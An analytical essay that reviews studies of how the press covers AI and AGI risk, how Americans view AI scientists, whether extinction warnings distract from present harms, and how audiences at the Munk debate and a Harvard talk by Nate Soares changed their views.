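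The ten most mentioned scholars received 77% of the mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the sample in each country received none. All 300 people were highly cited, but the ten most mentioned were not the ten most cited. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) mistakenly reports that they were. The ten most mentioned had only 8% to 9% of the sample's citations, and the ten most cited received 7.5% of the mentions in Britain and 3.6% in the United States.

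The Reuters Institute found no statistical relationship between citations and press mentions in a sample of leading scholars. This suggests that reporters choose among such scholars by something other than what colleagues think of their work. It doesn't mean that reporters ignore competence, because the sample included no one else.

Ties to industry were the best predictor of mentions. Only 49 of the 300 scholars had them, but those 49 received 65% of the mentions. After adjusting for citations, gender and length of career, the institute estimated that scholars with industry ties received 35 times as many mentions as others in Britain and 21 times as many in the United States, but it warned that these estimates were very uncertain. The unadjusted ratios of mentions per person are smaller, at about 8 in Britain and 11 in the United States. Company press offices may explain part of the gap,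 but companies also hire academics who are already well known, so fame may have led to the job.

A list this short makes public debate depend heavily on a few people. Twelve scholars had more than 30 mentions each, and nine of them had strong industry ties. If three or four of the twelve changed their minds about AI, newspaper readers might conclude that the field had. But the study period ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and the study counted every kind of mention, including those in articles about a scholar's new product or prize.

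### "AI experts" and an "outside expert"

*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles on AI from January to March 2024. Of the people the newspaper quoted, 67% worked in the commercial technology industry. The other 33% included academics and officials. Only 3.5% of the people it mentioned came from civil society organisations.

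Barakat also looked at how the *Times* used the word "expert". Several articles called people from technology companies "AI experts", while another called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, an "outside expert". The newspaper usually went to companies for explanations of what a technology could do. Academics and nonprofit leaders appeared less often, typically as sceptics, and one article referred to "civil society groups and academics" without naming any. Barakat thinks this teaches readers that the real experts are inside the industry. But reporters also use "outside" to show that a speaker has no stake in the product, which counts in the speaker's favour.

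The 67% figure is hard to assess because Barakat doesn't say how many articles she read or what rules she used to sort people. She works for a firm that studies the politics of technology and is openly critical of the industry's influence. Much news about AI is also news about companies, and an article about a new product will naturally quote the people launching it. The equivalent figure for coverage of cars or medicines would be a useful comparison.

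Even an exact figure would not show which way the newspaper's coverage leaned on AGI risk. LeCun worked for Meta in early 2024, so he would count as a commercial technology source, along with Altman and Amodei. A reporter could quote only people in the industry and still present both extremes of the argument about extinction.

### A cautious press before ChatGPT

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that news coverage echoed company enthusiasm less than critics allege, even if company voices dominate the news. The study examined 208 articles mainly about AI, published between July 2021 and June 2022 in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, such as whether it stressed AI's benefits or its costs. The students agreed closely on the subset of articles that the team used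 to check their coding.

Benefits were more prominent in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. Few articles made grand promises, and more described AI as falling short of earlier ones. The most common complaint, in over half the articles, was that the technology didn't work well enough.

Overall, more articles stressed benefits than costs because of the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied 100 of the 208 articles and stressed benefits in 58% of them. In the other two newspapers combined, costs were more prominent in 46% of articles and benefits in 34%.

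The tone varied a great deal with the people quoted.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product under discussion | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Vicsek and colleagues counted university researchers as invested when the article was about something the researchers themselves were building, so an academic post didn't guarantee a detached opinion. Activists were the most critical sources, but only eight of the 208 articles quoted them. Seven of those eight stressed drawbacks.

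These figures don't prove that sources set the tone, because a story's subject could determine both. An editor will want a civil liberties campaigner in a story about police surveillance and the inventor in a story about a new medical scanner. Reporters can also depart from their sources' views. Of the *New York Times* articles that quoted only invested people, 38% still stressed costs, usually because the journalist added the criticism. In the *Wall Street Journal*, 7% did.

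### Where the press studies disagree

The Reuters Institute and Barakat describe a press that depends on industry, while Vicsek and colleagues describe a fairly sober one. These findings can all be right, because the first two studies counted speakers and the third mainly measured tone. Vicsek and colleagues also found that someone from a company appeared in three quarters of their articles. They disagree more directly with scholars who have called AI coverage mostly hype, but their evidence comes from a year before ChatGPT appeared, when coverage was lower than in 2019.

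Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after it. They gathered 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular free news sites, including the BBC, Fox News and the *Times of India*, and used software to label what each sentence about AI described. The number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. (Their abstract says media attention rose tenfold, but these figures show a rise of a little over sixfold.) The share of articles with language about danger rose from 38% to 45%, and words for warning became three times as common. References to leaders also became more common, as did reported statements, some of which came from ChatGPT itself.

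They also had two people read 400 sentences that contained language about danger. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of these sentences before ChatGPT and about two thirds afterwards. Part of the increase came from threats with no stated mechanism, whose share roughly doubled to about 30%. But much of it came from worries about fraud and other misuse, so the increase doesn't measure alarm about extinction specifically. The 18 sites don't include the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, so the results don't show how those newspapers' coverage changed.

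None of these studies isolates coverage of AGI risk. In the articles that Vicsek and colleagues read, the term "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The 67% figure describes AI news in general, so it doesn't show that company staff dominate the debate about extinction, which is a small and unusual part of that news. A retired scientist like Hinton or a self-taught writer like Yudkowsky may get far more space in articles about extinction than in articles about chatbots. Researchers could test this by collecting only articles that mention extinction or loss of control, then recording where each speaker works and how they view the risk.

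### What Americans think of AI scientists

Being in the news doesn't make someone trusted. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared American adults' opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed a panel recruited by random sampling, so their results represent American adults much better than a poll of volunteers could. They asked about climate scientists in November 2023, and about the other two groups in February 2024 and February 2025. Each time, between 1,538 and 1,716 people rated 13 statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

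AI scientists came out worst overall in both years. These are some of the average scores, with higher numbers more favourable:

| Quality | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
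| Benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the difference to worry about unintended consequences. AI scientists did score lowest on that measure, but the gap between them and other scientists was not unusually large there. In 2025 they trailed scientists in general by 0.52 points on unintended consequences and by 0.59 on trustworthiness. Their gaps with climate scientists on unintended consequences, trustworthiness and shared values were all about the same size.

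Of the 13 statements, AI scientists scored highest on competence, where they trailed scientists in general by 0.26 points. Americans seem to think AI scientists are competent, but seem less sure that those scientists want what the public wants. This is a reasonable distinction for a layperson to draw, and it resembles the one between knowing how to build a system and knowing how much risk other people should bear.

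People's opinions of AI scientists also depended little on their own politics. In 2025 the gap between liberals and conservatives was 0.28 points, compared with 0.85 for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists in 2023. Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI has not become a partisan issue in the United States, "at least not yet". The last survey was more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face and the arguments in Washington that followed it.

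The news that people followed made little difference either. Political ideology and choice of news outlets together accounted for 7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists in 2025, compared with 38% for scientists in general. The team had measured news habits in March 2023, so some were out of date, but the same measurements still predicted opinions of scientists in general well. Either news outlets covered AI scientists similarly, or readers weren't getting their opinions of these scientists from the news.

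The survey can't show whom Americans believe about AGI because its questions covered AI scientists as a group. One respondent may have pictured a university professor and another Sam Altman. The group includes both Bengio and LeCun, and someone who distrusts the whole profession would have the same score whether she discounted Bengio's warning as hype or LeCun's reassurance as salesmanship.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

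Critics of the coverage worry more about which risks the public stops noticing than about who is believed. Price quotes a 2023 *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about extinction of obsessing "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others". If attention to one risk reduces attention to others, reading a front-page story about extinction should make people less concerned about biased hiring software or deepfakes.

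In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One randomly assigned group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. The other groups read about AI's present harms, read about its benefits, or read nothing. All the headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

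The warnings about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing present harms. In every group of the third experiment, including people who had just read five headlines about existential risk, people considered present harms such as deepfakes and discrimination more likely than existential ones.

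In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. It did not appear in the larger third experiment, so it was probably a fluke, but the paper's title still slightly overstates the results.

The ratings may also have been too easy a test. A person can rate both deepfakes and extinction at nine out of ten, whereas money and parliamentary time are limited. Hoes and Gilardi also collected some rankings, but their published conclusion relies on the ratings. A harder test would have people divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. Participants also read five headlines only once, which is very different from reading about extinction for years.

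Critics who say that the extinction debate is a distraction often mean that it distracts governments and funders rather than newspaper readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the experiments as evidence against a simple distracting effect on individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction shifts funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

### The Munk Debate and the Harvard talk

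Two live audiences voted on AI risk before and after hearing experts discuss it. The first vote was at a June 2023 debate held by the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion beforehand. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of three percentage points towards LeCun and Mitchell. The organisers declared them the winners, although most of the audience still sided with Bengio and Tegmark.

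A notice from Munk Debates (2023) presents the three-point swing as only 3% of the audience changing their opinions, which doesn't follow. A swing is the difference between the shares of the audience that switched each way. If 13% had switched to LeCun's side and 10% to Bengio's, nearly a quarter of the audience would have changed their opinions, and the swing would still be three points. The voting system also apparently failed, and the organisers collected the second vote by email, so some of the swing may reflect who replied.

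In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard University about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the argument for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin of the physics department, who raised objections, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the audience's estimates of the probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median rose from about 50% to about 70%.

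The rise in the median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, and the one above 40–60% was 60–80%, so the median couldn't rise by less than 20 points. The average rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs and two lowered them. The newcomers may have learned something the experts already knew, or the experts may have noticed weaknesses that the newcomers couldn't see. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and ten experts are too few to support much of a conclusion about experts in general.

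The Munk audience moved slightly towards the sceptics, while the Harvard audience moved towards alarm. LeCun and Mitchell were on stage in 2023 to argue their own case, whereas Kestin raised objections at Harvard as a moderator, not an opponent. The events also took place nearly three years apart and asked different questions. The comparison therefore fits the idea that people move towards whoever argues in front of them, but doesn't establish it. The Harvard results also come from the speaker and the moderator, though they published the limitations of their survey in some detail.

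### Why neither audience stands for the public

People who spend an evening at a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are not typical. Before Soares spoke, 57% of the matched respondents put the risk at 40% or higher. The formula for non-response bias also applies to attendance. If people with that opinion were three times as likely as others to come, they would make up about 31% of the population the audience came from; if they were ten times as likely, about 12%. Nobody knows the right multiplier, so we can infer almost nothing from the 57% about opinion in Boston, let alone the United States.

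The Harvard survey shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. It asked whether people agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Before the talk, 93% of the audience members surveyed agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Time may explain some of the difference. But the two Harvard groups were on the same campus only two years apart, and someone could choose between their results to portray Harvard as calm or alarmed.

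Self-selection can also distort measured changes of opinion. About 180 people came to the talk, but only half are in the matched results. Forty answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left early because Soares hadn't convinced them, the average shift among those who stayed would overstate the shift in the whole audience. People who come to such an event may also be unusually willing to change their minds or unusually interested in these arguments.

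Hoes and Gilardi's volunteers were not a random sample of the public either, but this weakens the experiments less because the researchers assigned headlines at random. The groups should have been alike before reading, so any large difference afterwards probably came from the headlines. The Munk and Harvard events had no comparison group of people who did not attend.

### Whether credentials change minds

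None of this evidence shows whether the public gives more weight to a warning because of who delivers it. Hoes and Gilardi varied the message. The Harvard audience heard one speaker, who is not particularly famous as a scientist, and the Munk audience heard a Turing Award winner on each side. *Public perception of scientists* describes an experiment on how scientists' social background, politics and professional characteristics affect public opinion of them, but it isn't about AI. No known experiment on AGI risk varies only the speaker's credentials, though one may exist.

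An experiment to test whether credentials make claims about AGI risk more persuasive would not be hard to run. Researchers could write one short warning about AGI and one short reassurance, and attribute each at random to a Turing Award winner, the head of an AI company, a self-taught writer or no named source. With as many participants as Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, each of the eight groups would have 600 people. If the prize winner's name made both messages more persuasive, credentials would be influencing what readers believe. If it helped only the warning, or helped only among people who were already worried, readers would be using credentials mainly to support an opinion they already held.
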